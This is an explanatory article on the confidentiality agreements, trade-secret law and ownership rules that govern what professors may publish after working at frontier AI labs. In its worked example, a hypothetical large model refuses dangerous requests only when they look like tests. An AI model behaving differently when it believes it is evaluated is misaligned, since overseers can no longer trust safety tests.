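# What professors may publish and teach after working at a frontier AI lab

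## What a professor signs, and what kinds of knowledge are at stake

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable AI models. In recent years they have hired many university professors. Some resign from their universities, while others take leave for a year or two to work on a company research team and then go back to their students. ifanr's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article on scientists moving to AI companies, cites a rough count by The Atlantic of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading firms.

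One attraction of working at a lab is access to its models and resources. Chandar and Frazier (2026) point out in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that lab staff work with models months ahead of anything the public can use. That matters a great deal to people who study AI safety, or how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. According to ifanr, when the Berkeley professor Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind, she said she needed the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires.

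To get access to a frontier AI lab, a professor has to agree to confidentiality. She returns with knowledge that her colleagues and students would like to have and that outsiders could use to judge the labs, but the agreements she signed limit what she may do with it.

Her university expects nearly the opposite. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), which the faculty senate last revised in 2016, prohibits research programmes that require secrecy. A programme counts as secret if any part of the sponsoring documents is unpublishable, or if a sponsor is likely to delay publication for more than 90 days while it checks for its own confidential information. It also counts as secret if the work relies so heavily on confidential data that a group member without access could not participate fully in the intellectual work. Stanford does not accept secret theses for degrees.

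Under Harvard's similar policy, *Openness in Research* (2014), the university turns down research money from any sponsor that wants to approve publications. A sponsor may see a paper up to 30 days before submission, and the same period applies to talks. It may comment and flag its own confidential information but may not demand unilateral changes.

Both universities let researchers protect confidential information that an outside party has shared with them, so long as that party identifies the exact sentences it objects to. *Openness versus Secrecy in Scientific Research* (2012) lists several legitimate reasons for withholding information, including protecting credit for a discovery, intellectual property, the privacy of research subjects and national security.

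These policies govern only research on campus and contracts that the university itself enters. A professor on leave signs her own contract with the company, so the 30-day and 90-day limits don't apply to it. The university's rules affect her again when she returns. Stanford does not consider scholarly work in appointments and promotions unless its full Advisory Board can examine it, so two years of confidential research may not count toward either. A new campus project that depends on the lab's data could also fail the secrecy test. Stanford's research staff use the *Openness in Research Checklist* to look for such problems in both nondisclosure agreements and grant documents.

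### The papers, in the order a professor meets them

The first contract comes with the job offer. The law firm Orrick publishes a model offer letter that makes signing a "Confidential Information and Invention Assignment Agreement" a condition of employment. OpenAI's staff sign an agreement of the same name when they start, according to the General Release that OpenAI (2024) wrote for departing employees. The agreement contains two separate promises that people often confuse.

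One contract a professor may sign is a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids a person to reveal information the company treats as confidential. An NDA does not ordinarily cover what is already public, or a professor's opinions about it. Its scope therefore depends largely on how the company defines "confidential". In its 2024 release, OpenAI counted know-how, staffing, practices and "philosophies" as proprietary information, alongside trade secrets and computer programs. Taken literally, that definition would cover much of what anyone learns in a job.

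Trade-secret law applies whether or not the professor signs the NDA. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The law does not protect general skill and knowledge, which is the ability and experience that a worker gains in a job and may lawfully use afterwards.

The other promise is the invention assignment, which gives the company ownership of what a person creates while working for it. The template in ELInfoNet's *Confidentiality & Invention-Assignment Agreement* covers inventions, ideas and concepts, conceived alone or with others, if they relate to the company's actual or anticipated business. The employee must also help with patents and copyrights after leaving. These terms don't determine what the professor may discuss, because a company can own an idea and still let her publish it.

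Several US states require an exception for inventions that employees develop entirely on their own time, without the company's equipment or confidential information, and that are unrelated to its business. The last condition is hard for an AI researcher to meet, because almost anything she might think of relates to an AI company's business. If she keeps meeting her doctoral students during the leave, it may be unclear who owns an idea that comes up in a meeting.

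While a professor works at the lab, the main restriction is prepublication review, meaning she must submit any paper or talk for the company's approval before making it public. The word "review" can mislead academics, because a sponsor under Harvard's policy reads and comments, while an employer can refuse permission, even for reasons unrelated to confidential information. Review does not give the company ownership of the work. Whether it covers papers she writes after leaving depends on the wording of her contract.

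Outsiders also can't easily tell whether someone shows a lab a draft out of duty or courtesy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says that he showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, and that he speaks only for himself. Carlsmith, who is not a professor, had not yet started the job. His remark does not establish that a contract required him to share the draft.

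An exit agreement is a contract that a lab offers to someone who is leaving, often with a release of legal claims and new duties of silence. It generally adds to the entry agreement rather than replacing it. OpenAI's 2024 release, for instance, leaves the earlier confidentiality and invention terms in full force. A professor who refuses to sign an exit agreement takes on no new duties but is still bound by all the duties in the entry agreement.

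The addition that has caused the most trouble is the non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, even with facts or opinions that are not confidential. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that OpenAI's version would have barred former employees from criticising the company even on the basis of publicly known facts. Suppose a professor reads in a newspaper that her old lab skipped a safety test, and she calls the decision reckless in a lecture. She may well have broken a non-disparagement clause, though not an NDA. If the test's method is public, a neutral account of how it works would breach neither. Neither kind of promise can block a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law shields from retaliation and from contracts that require silence.

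Last, she may still own part of the company through vested equity, meaning shares or similar units that she has already earned. Vested equity restricts nothing by itself, but it gives her a reason to care how the company is doing, and a company can attach conditions to keeping it, as OpenAI did with its exit agreement. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, so she may still hold them long after leaving the job. A stock-market listing would make them easier to sell. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for a planned public offering, includes an application to list on Nasdaq. The filing also provides for a special Class E share for employees, with limited votes and no economic rights, so holding Anthropic shares will not always mean having a financial stake.

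### Employees, contractors and others

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, spent a two-year leave at OpenAI that ended in 2024. According to Zhang Yaqi's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a summary of reporting by The Information, Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March 2026, and Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic that July. The same month, the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won the most prestigious award in his field and minutes later announced a job in OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). In October the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint most of the company's board.

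The Berkeley computer scientist Joey Gonzalez, whom Zhang quotes, says academics would ideally gain experience in industry and bring it back to the classroom, but he expects most of his colleagues now on sabbatical at AI labs to stay there. A 2026 working paper that ifanr cites followed about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States and found that roughly 70% of those who had moved to companies were still at one five years later. Fairly few people can speak from experience about returning to academia.

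They also joined the labs on different terms. OpenAI's *Global Employee and Contractor Privacy Policy* lists employees, individual contractors, consultants, interns, agency workers and directors as separate categories. It is a data-protection notice and does not cover what each group signs, but it gives an idea of how many ways there are to work for a lab.

The company probably treats a professor on full-time leave from her university as an ordinary employee, with the standard entry agreement, a grant of equity and any exit papers the company uses. A professor who works there part-time may sign the same documents while teaching in the same week, which makes it much harder to prove that she did a piece of work "entirely on her own time".

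A contractor signs a consulting or services agreement, may have more room to negotiate it, and may hold no stake in the company. In *Openness on OpenAI*, when a reader named Aram raised the threat to departing employees' shares, Aaronson replied, "As a temporary contractor, I don't have equity." He had written earlier in the thread that, as far as he knew, he was under no non-disparagement agreement. Contractors are not always free of such clauses. Aram mentioned in his comment that he had turned down a consulting agreement over one, though he did not name the company.

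The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that Stubbs remains on the Harvard faculty. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Stubbs presumably owes the company some duty of confidentiality, but he has no shares to lose. His role is to advise and appoint directors, so there may be little research of his to review.

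### Which contracts are public

OpenAI's 2024 exit letter and General Release are public. The release refers to the entry agreement as an attached exhibit, but the public copy omits it. That is a serious gap, because OpenAI uses the entry agreement to define confidential information and claim ownership of inventions.

OpenAI posts some other employment documents itself. One of them, the *Applicant Arbitration Agreement*, covers legal disputes between the company and job applicants and does not address publishing. The Orrick and ELInfoNet texts are templates, so they are a fair guide to what is usual in American companies but don't show what a particular professor signed.

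What the public knows about agreements at Anthropic and Google DeepMind comes more from statements and press reports than from the contracts themselves. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, for example, has written that anyone who signed a non-disparagement agreement with the company is free to say so. Outsiders can learn something about the company's policy from that, but not the agreement's wording. Consulting agreements, internal publication rules and any special terms a well-known professor negotiated mostly stay private. So the reliability of a claim that academics at a lab cannot publish something depends on whether it comes from a contract, from someone who signed one, or from a guess.

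### Five kinds of lab knowledge

Contracts divide information by who owns it and who may see it. Dividing it by content is more useful for working out what a professor can teach or publish. What a professor learns about safety at a lab falls into roughly five kinds.

1. Published methods. These are techniques that the company has already described in papers, blog posts or open code. She can teach them like anyone else. What she knows and others don't is which of them the lab actually relies on, and that may well be confidential.

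2. General skill and judgement. She has learned how to design a test that a model cannot easily game, how to tell early that an experiment is going wrong, and which problems deserve a student's year. Much of this is tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put fully into words. The law mostly lets her keep it, although contract language as broad as OpenAI's "know how" pulls the other way.

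3. Unpublished results, including failures. News that a promising safety method does not work could save an outside group months of effort, and the company may see no reason to write it up. An NDA will normally cover such results until the company clears them. Some get out informally, as when Aaronson mentioned in a blog comment that OpenAI had built and tested a hidden watermark for ChatGPT's text.

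4. Technical details of models, data and safeguards. This covers how the company builds a model, what it trains the model on, and exactly what makes a filter block a request. The case for secrecy is strongest here. Competitors would pay for the information, and a precise description of a safeguard can help someone get around it.

5. Facts about the company's conduct. Did it run the tests it had promised? How much computing power did its safety team really get, and what did managers do when someone raised a concern? The answers may contain nothing technical. An NDA can cover them, a non-disparagement clause can forbid criticism even after they become public, and whistleblower law sometimes protects a person who reports them.

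A single remark can contain several of these kinds of knowledge. A professor back from a lab might hear a student propose a new way to screen dangerous requests and reply, "Don't bother. We tried it, the filter missed anything in Welsh, and they launched it anyway." She has disclosed an unpublished failure, a weakness in a safeguard and a fact about the company's conduct. If she had said only "Don't bother", she would have shared only her judgement. But that judgement rests on the failed experiment, and it isn't clear that she can use it without also using the experiment's result.

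## Trade secrets, nondisclosure agreements and the skill a professor may keep

A professor who tells a student "Don't bother" may face claims under both trade-secret law and contract law. Companies that sue former staff often bring both. The law professors Camilla Hrdy and Christopher Seaman explain in *Beyond Trade Secrecy* (2024) that companies do this because a court that finds no trade secret may still find that the worker broke the contract.

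### What counts as a trade secret

The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Its definition of a trade secret, in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the government's official text, has three conditions:

1. The information is financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information. Methods, procedures and code all count, in any form.
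2. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. It has independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

The first condition excludes almost nothing, and a lab can usually meet the second by pointing to its access controls and the NDA itself. The third depends on who must not know the information. The definition used to refer to what "the public" knew, but in 2016 Congress changed "the public" to people who could get economic value from the information. So a training trick that engineers at every large lab use is not a trade secret, even if few ordinary people have heard of it. Nor is a result that a competent researcher could readily piece together from published papers.

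Safety research often has economic value. A model that doesn't behave reliably is hard to sell, and a lab's rivals would save money by learning which methods work. Facts about a lab's conduct fit the definition of a trade secret less well. If a lab skipped a test, the news would embarrass it, but a competitor couldn't build anything with the information. The lab would need to show that secrecy gives it some advantage besides avoiding bad publicity.

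Most states have adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law with very similar conditions. New York still relies on judge-made rules. The federal Act leaves state claims in place, so a company can bring both federal and state claims. It also covers conduct abroad if the person responsible is a US citizen or permanent resident, or if an act that furthered the offence took place in the United States. It may therefore still apply to a professor who returns to a university in Toronto or Oxford.

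### Why a lecture can be a disclosure

Under the Act, a person can misappropriate a trade secret by acquiring it through improper means, such as theft or bribery. A professor who learned the secret in the ordinary course of her job hasn't done that, but she would still misappropriate it if she disclosed or used it without consent when she knew or had reason to know that she had a duty to keep it confidential. If she signed an NDA on her first day, she would find it hard to deny knowing about this duty.

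Disclosure alone can violate the Act, even if no competitor hires the speaker, she earns nothing from it and nobody in the audience works in the industry. A conference talk, a preprint or a set of slides on a course website can therefore be a violation, and the Act has no general exception for scholarship. A paper may even harm the company more than losing an engineer to a rival. The rival wants to keep what she knows to itself, whereas a paper gives the information to every rival at once, and information that is generally known is no longer a trade secret.

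Her listeners may have duties too. A student or co-author who knows that the information came from someone with a duty of secrecy can be liable for using it or passing it on. The Act also covers some people who learn a trade secret by accident and find out that it is one before they have materially changed their position. A co-author who gets a letter from the lab before starting a joint paper is in a weaker position than one who gets it a year after publication.

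"Use" of a trade secret is broader than most academics would expect. Hrdy and Seaman quote a 2021 federal appeals court decision, *Oakwood Laboratories v. Thanoo*, under which use includes relying on a secret to assist or accelerate research. A supervisor who steers her group around a dead end she saw at the lab might fall within that definition without publishing anything confidential. The same decision limits use to exploitation that is likely to injure the owner or enrich the defendant. That should help a university group with nothing to sell, though perhaps not one that releases a free tool competing with the lab's product.

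If the company wins, the court can order the professor to stop and to take steps to protect the secret, such as taking down slides. It can also award damages for the company's actual loss, plus any unjust gain to the professor not already counted in that loss, or a reasonable royalty instead. A professor rarely gains much money from a paper, so any dispute over damages would probably be about the company's loss, which is hard to measure. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award extra damages of up to twice that amount and make the professor pay the company's legal fees. If the company sued in bad faith, it may have to pay the professor's legal fees.

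The company has three years to sue from when it discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation. If the professor published a public paper, the company will find it hard to argue that it couldn't have noticed.

Trade-secret theft can also be a crime, but the ordinary offence requires the thief to know that the act will injure the owner to someone else's benefit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). An unguarded answer in a seminar falls far short of that standard, though copying a folder of files on the last day of work comes much closer to meeting it.

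### Skill, memory and knowing what failed

A worker may keep her general skill and knowledge, including what she learned at the company's expense. Without this rule, people could hardly change jobs within their own field. It is hard to distinguish skill from information. Roughly, skill is what she could apply to anybody's problem, and a secret is a fact about how this company solved its own. For example, being able to spot from a training curve that a run is going wrong is skill, but knowing what the lab's own curve looked like last March is information.

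Professors have an advantage here over new graduates because many arrive with a long public record of their work. If a professor had published on testing language models for ten years before taking leave, the lab would struggle to show that it owns her ability to design a good test.

In principle, information she remembers is treated the same as information on her laptop. The federal definition covers intangible information regardless of whether or how anyone has stored it, and Hrdy and Seaman cite scholarship on cases in which courts restricted a former employee's use of remembered information. Having taken no documents makes wilful theft harder to prove, but it is not a complete defence. Memory is also hard to police, because two years after leaving she may not know whether an idea came from a lab meeting, a conference or her own thinking.

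Negative know-how, or knowledge of what failed, causes the most trouble for a researcher. The statutory definition of a trade secret is not limited to successes. An expensive failure has value as a secret because competitors who don't know about it may pay to repeat it. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act gives almost the same example, of long and costly research proving that a process will not work.

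It is harder to define what counts as using knowledge of a failure than what counts as disclosing it. A professor who knows that a method doesn't work can't forget it. If declining to try the method counted as use, she could obey the law only by wasting time on it. The trade-secret lawyer Charles Tait Graves, whose critique of negative knowledge Hrdy and Seaman cite, argues that courts should carefully separate actionable use from merely having the knowledge. On that view, she could probably leave the method out of her own plans, but writing "this method fails" in a paper would still be a disclosure.

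### Inevitable disclosure

Some companies have gone to court before a former employee disclosed anything. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond*, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 1995. Redmond had left PepsiCo for Quaker Oats, a direct competitor in sports drinks, and he knew time-sensitive secrets about PepsiCo's product. The court upheld a temporary order against him, reasoning that he would inevitably disclose those secrets in the new job and break his confidentiality agreement. Under this doctrine, an employee's best efforts to keep quiet may not be enough, because the new job itself creates the risk.

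California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis for the law firm Beck Reed Riden, Sarah Tishler traces this rule to two state decisions. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), the court reasoned that the doctrine would turn ordinary employment agreements into noncompetes, contracts that stop a person from working for a competitor. California law voids them. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), the court held that merely possessing a secret isn't misappropriation.

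The federal Act falls between the two. A court may restrain threatened misappropriation but may not stop a person from taking a job. Any conditions it puts on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so the state's rule will often help their former staff. It may not help a professor who lives in another state or whose contract names another state's law. Even then, returning to a university looks quite different from Redmond's move, because the professor isn't joining a competitor, and a court can forbid her to publish one particular secret without keeping her out of the classroom. She also chooses what to write about, so although a lawyer for the lab might argue that professors are paid to disclose things, nothing about the post forces her to disclose that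 secret. The doctrine would be a more realistic threat if she also consulted for another AI company.

### How far an NDA can reach

An NDA can cover information that trade-secret law does not protect. Hrdy and Seaman cite a survey estimating that about 57% of US employees in 2017 were definitely or probably bound by an NDA, and that another 8.5% did not know whether they were. Few NDAs are public, so Hrdy and Seaman collected 446 that companies had disclosed in federal trade-secret cases from a single year, 2016 to 2017, and coded their terms by hand.

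| | Trade-secret law | The 446 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Information that is valuable because it is secret | 97% cover "confidential" information and 63% "proprietary" information |
| What it forbids | Improper acquisition, disclosure and use | 99% forbid disclosure and 88% forbid use |
| How long it lasts | As long as the information stays secret | 93% set no time limit |
| General skill | The worker keeps it | 4% expressly exclude it |
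| Other exclusions | Generally known, readily ascertainable or independently derived information | Nearly 40% exclude nothing at all |
| Lawyers' fees | Only in cases of bad faith or wilful and malicious conduct | 48% let the employer recover them |

These figures come from the contracts of people who ended up in court, which may not be typical. The collection also grew out of an earlier study of noncompetes, which California employers have little reason to use. Agreements at San Francisco AI companies could be narrower or just as broad.

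What an NDA covers depends first on how it defines confidential information. One Google employment agreement, which became public through a lawsuit, covered any information about the company or its business, in any form, unless it was already common knowledge. The information did not have to be valuable, so the size of a safety team or the cancellation of a project would qualify. It is unclear whether researchers at Google DeepMind sign the same text today.

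The term "nondisclosure agreement" also leaves out the ban on use. Hrdy and Seaman prefer "confidentiality agreement" for that reason, and they point out that the ban can apply to information a person can't help remembering, even if she uses it by accident. A professor might therefore break the contract by giving advice based on confidential information, even if she never reveals that information.

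The contract may include exceptions that narrow the definition. The most common covers information that is already public or becomes public through no fault of the employee. If another former employee leaks a test result and a newspaper prints it, the professor can ordinarily discuss the article. But if she confirms that the figures are correct, she adds information that the newspaper did not have.

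Another exception covers what she knew before she joined. Some contracts make the employee prove this with written records, which is hard for most workers but easier for academics, who have papers, grant applications and lecture slides. It would be sensible for a professor to write down and date her unpublished ideas before her first day.

A further exception covers independent development. It helps the professor's colleagues more than the professor, who can hardly claim to have discovered independently what she already knew. A colleague who has never seen the lab's work may discover the same thing and publish it freely, as trade-secret law also allows. If the professor tells the colleague where to look, both may lose the exception.

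A residuals clause would deal with the memory problem more directly. It lets someone who has seen confidential information use whatever stays in her unaided memory, usually provided she did not memorise it on purpose. Companies negotiate these clauses when their engineers need to see a partner's technology and then return to their own products. The clauses generally don't license patents or copyrights, and some permit use but not publication. A professor would need to read the wording closely, because a right to use what she remembers would let her choose better projects but not necessarily write a paper about the lab's failures.

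Hrdy and Seaman coded seven kinds of exclusion in employment contracts, and residuals were not among them. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's entry agreement has a residuals clause. A well-known professor might have enough bargaining power to ask for one.

### Where courts stop enforcing

Courts have traditionally enforced confidentiality agreements without much scrutiny, usually reasoning that an NDA restricts only what a person may disclose and, unlike a noncompete, does not keep her out of work. IPWatchdog's *The New Challenge to Employee Confidentiality Agreements* (2023) draws the same distinction, calling the noncompete a blunt instrument that prevents fair competition as well as unfair.

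*Structural Dynamics*, a 1975 Michigan case, shows that a confidentiality agreement can restrict even the use of general skill. The court found that the former employees had taken skill and knowledge but no trade secrets. It still held that they had broken their confidentiality agreements, which did not exclude general skill, and ordered an injunction and royalties for three years. It refused to enforce a noncompete in the same contracts.

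Most courts sort information into trade secrets, other confidential information and general skill, and let contracts protect the first two. But they don't always examine closely which category information belongs in. In *Orthofix v. Hunter* (2015), a medical-device salesman had promised never to use or disclose any confidential information he acquired in the job. The trial court found no trade secrets and thought the company was really complaining about his skills. An appeals court reversed and upheld the agreement, which Hrdy and Seaman think probably covered his general knowledge.

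California has moved furthest the other way. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a securities trader had signed an agreement that treated as confidential anything "used or usable in" the business of trading securities, except information generally known in the industry. The California Court of Appeal held that this exception did not make the agreement enforceable, because his speciality, statistical arbitrage, is profitable only when the methods are not generally known. The agreement would have barred him from his profession for life, so the court treated it as a noncompete in effect and declared the confidentiality provisions void.

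A San Francisco trial court applied *Brown* to Google's agreement in January 2022. Google argued that the text did not stop employees from describing their skills to a new employer, but the court found that the agreement's definition of confidential information in effect did. The case concerned a company that runs a frontier lab, but it is a single trial-court ruling. Even Hrdy, who favours stricter limits, called the opinion "quite extreme" on the blog Written Description (2023).

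Elsewhere, judges applying Wisconsin law have refused to enforce unlimited nondisclosure agreements that cover more than trade secrets, and a federal appeals court did much the same under Puerto Rican law in *TLS Management v. Rodríguez-Toledo*. Employers in California can still cite older decisions such as *Fowler v. Varian* (1987), which the employment law firm Littler quotes for the rule that agreements protecting proprietary information are lawful. They can also argue that *Brown* involved an unusually broad definition of confidential information.

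Hrdy and Seaman propose reversing the default, so that a workplace confidentiality agreement reaching beyond trade secrets would be unenforceable unless the employer proves that it protects real secrets and doesn't act as a noncompete. The protection would end once the information is no longer secret. Businesses object that they need contracts to protect valuable information. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a student law review article, answers that other areas of law already protect the most valuable part of that information.

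*Brown* should help a professor whose agreement covered nearly everything about AI safety, since nobody can build a research career only on what is already generally known. Her case would be weaker than Brown's in one respect, because a court might notice that she still has a salary, students and plenty of public material to work on. Even if she got the agreement thrown out, the company could still sue under trade-secret law. Challenging the agreement could also be slow and expensive. Brown lost in arbitration and again in the trial court before he won on appeal. A professor who receives a stern letter from a lab's lawyers may well decide not to publish the disputed paragraph.

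### The AI lawsuits

Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (October 2026) say AI companies are turning to trade-secret suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and because other forms of intellectual property give AI little protection. xAI's case against OpenAI is one of the most prominent.

According to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. xAI accused two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code and other material, and it sued OpenAI that September. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) replied that the complaint didn't allege that OpenAI itself had acquired, used or even known about the secrets.

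Judge Rita Lin agreed and dismissed the claims on 24 February 2026, with leave to amend by 17 March. Before ruling, she remarked of one worker that xAI's theory was "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession", as Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* reported. According to Tishler's account of the order for Beck Reed Riden, xAI had described what the employees did before they joined OpenAI, but not what OpenAI did. In Li's case, xAI was partly responsible for that omission. A court had barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its files, and OpenAI withdrew its offer, so he never had a chance to use anything there.

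In March Judge Lin refused to pause the case for six months while xAI investigated, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI's new complaint focused on a presentation Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin dismissed it with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the claims again. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that one can't infer from such a request that OpenAI wanted Li to leak anything, according to Stempel's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

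The June ruling is relevant to professors because a recruitment talk is similar to an academic one. It protects the people who asked for the talk but does much less for the speaker, whom xAI is suing separately and who denies wrongdoing. By the same logic, a department could invite a returning colleague to present her recent work without becoming liable just for asking, though she would still have to be careful about what she put on her slides.

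She would also lose a practical advantage that OpenAI had. Tishler argues that it may be nearly impossible to prove from outside that a stolen file shaped a frontier model, because even the developers can't fully trace how a model comes to do what it does. Use of a secret would be easier to prove in a paper, which carries the professor's name and a date and which the company's lawyers can compare with an internal report.

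Companies can also prove hidden use by inference. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a start-up founded by a former executive of the plaintiff demonstrated advanced self-driving just ten weeks after an employee left the plaintiff. The court accepted that such speed was evidence of copying. A university group that gets results without the usual failed attempts might attract similar suspicion, though companies usually have less reason to sue a university than a rival.

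Other unproven allegations are still being litigated. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, io Products (a hardware start-up that OpenAI had acquired) and two former Apple employees, alleging a coordinated scheme to take confidential information (Law360, *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*). The following month Apple alleged that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). In October OpenAI accused one of its own former employees of taking files about an unreleased product to Apple (Law360, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

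All these AI suits are about people moving between companies. None targets an academic's paper or teaching, but that is weak evidence about how often labs object to either. Hrdy and Seaman note that many disputes end in a private settlement or go to arbitration, so a lab could have stopped a paper without leaving a court record.

### A worked example: the method that failed

Suppose an academic group publishes a method for training models to refuse dangerous requests. It works well on models small enough for a university to train. A professor on leave helps a lab try it on a much larger model. It fails because the larger model refuses dangerous requests only when they look like tests. The lab doesn't publish this result. After the professor returns to campus, a student proposes to spend two years extending the method.

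This section assumes that the professor's NDA uses a definition of confidential information similar to Google's old one. The NDA covers any information about the company's business that is not generally known, forbids its use and disclosure, and has no time limit. It excludes public information but does not mention general skill.

The professor could start by giving a student a vague warning: "I wouldn't stake a whole thesis on that. Find out early whether it still works on bigger models." She is probably safe under the federal trade secret statute, because this advice looks like general skill. Many methods that work on small models fail on large ones, any experienced supervisor might say the same, and a rival who overheard it would learn almost nothing.

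The context could change that somewhat. If she praises four of the student's ideas and warns only against the fifth, and everybody knows what she worked on, the student may guess why. The NDA is more of a problem. Read literally, it may forbid her from using a confidential result to give advice, even if she doesn't disclose the result. After *Brown*, a California court would have good reason not to read it so literally, and the lab would have trouble proving that she relied on the result. A court that enforces such agreements as written might be less sympathetic to her.

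She takes a much greater risk if she gives a qualitative account, such as "We tried it on a far larger model. It learned to refuse only when it thought we were testing it." She has then disclosed that the project existed, how it ended and why. If competitors don't know this, it could save them months of work, so the lab has a plausible trade-secret claim based on negative know-how. Her best defence would be that researchers already know this kind of failure well, which leaves little value in the secret. That defence might succeed under the statute, but it is less likely to work against the NDA, which doesn't require the information to have economic value. The public may know the general pattern without knowing that this lab saw it with this method. Leaving out the word "we" would not help much if the student knows where she spent the past two years.

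She would have almost no argument left if she disclosed exact figures. If she drew a graph from memory showing the model size at which the refusals began to break down, how much training data the lab used and the failure rate at each stage, a competitor could use those numbers to decide when to abandon the method or how to repair it. The numbers are specific, expensive to reproduce and plainly not general skill. Drawing the graph from memory would disclose them just as copying a file would. She would probably be liable under both the statute and the contract, unless the lab had agreed or the figures were already public. The law separately protects confidential reports of the failure to a government agency.

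The professor has safer ways to get the same knowledge to the student. If another group has published a similar failure, she can assign that paper and discuss it in as much detail as she likes, provided she doesn't add that the lab saw the same thing. She can also ask the lab for permission, since consent removes the problem under the statute and normally under the contract. Or a colleague with no connection to the lab can choose to test the method on larger models and publish the result. The professor should stay out of that choice, because if she proposes the experiment knowing the answer, the lab could claim that she used its secret to speed up the research.

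The colleague's experiment also needs a model large enough to show the failure. If the university can't afford to train one, the student may have to rely on the vague warning.

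## Who controls a paper begun at the lab

The student in that example would be much better off if the professor had published the failed experiment while she still worked at the lab. Suppose the professor had started the paper there, but when her leave ends she has only half a draft, some graphs and the code that produced them. She would like to finish it on campus with the student as co-author, so she needs to know who owns this material and who has to approve the paper. The answers can differ, because the lab can stop a paper even if it contains nothing anyone would patent.

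### Two default rules of ownership

Under American patent law, an invention first belongs to the person who made it. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (2011) that hiring someone doesn't by itself give the employer her inventions. The employer needs a written assignment, so both labs and universities ask new staff to sign one. A professor on leave has therefore usually made promises to two institutions, and the promises may cover the same ideas.

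Copyright has the opposite default. An American employer counts as the legal author of whatever an employee writes as part of her job, so the lab owns her draft and code from the moment she writes them, whatever the invention assignment covers. Universities could try to claim their professors' articles on the same basis, but by long custom they don't. Yockey, in *Scholarly Portability in the Age of AI* (2026), calls this custom the "traditional academic works" exception and says it is common in university policies. A professor used to this exception may not realise that a company has no reason to offer it.

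### *Stanford v. Roche*

The 2011 case, usually known as *Stanford v. Roche*, began with Mark Holodniy, who joined Stanford's infectious-disease department as a research fellow in 1988. He wanted a better way to measure HIV in patients' blood using PCR, a method of copying DNA. He knew little about PCR, so his supervisor arranged for him to do research at Cetus, the small California company that had developed it. Cetus first required him to sign a visitor's confidentiality agreement.

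Over the next nine months Holodniy and Cetus employees devised a PCR-based test. He published the findings with Cetus co-authors and returned to Stanford, where he and his colleagues tried the test on patients. Stanford obtained three patents. Meanwhile, Roche bought Cetus's PCR business, including its rights under the visitor's form, and began selling HIV test kits. When Stanford sued Roche for infringement in 2005, Roche said it co-owned the patents.

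The outcome depended on a few words in two forms, which the Federal Circuit's *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (2009) compared:

| Date | Event | Effect, according to the court |
|---|---|---|
| June 1988 | Holodniy signs Stanford's form: "agree to assign" | A promise to transfer his rights at some later time |
| February 1989 | He signs Cetus's form: "will assign and do hereby assign" | An immediate transfer of rights in future inventions |
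| May 1992 | Stanford files the patent application | Full legal title passes to Cetus's successor by this date |
| May 1995 | Holodniy assigns his rights to Stanford in writing | Nothing, because he has no rights left to assign |

Signing the two agreements was a bit like promising a house to one buyer and then signing the deed over to another. The first buyer may have a complaint against the seller but doesn't get the house. Stanford lost even though its form was signed first. Because Roche held Holodniy's share of the patents, Stanford could not sue Roche over them, and the Federal Circuit ordered the lower court to dismiss the case.

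The company's form required the invention to be "a consequence of" Holodniy's access to Cetus. Stanford argued that it wasn't, because it came from information that wasn't confidential or because he had completed it after his visits ended. The court thought this argument deserved little discussion. Stanford also argued that the Bayh-Dole Act, which allocates rights in federally funded inventions, gave the university priority because federal grants had paid for some of the research. The Supreme Court took up this second argument and rejected it by seven votes to two. The Act lets a university keep an invention it already owns but doesn't take ownership away from the inventor.

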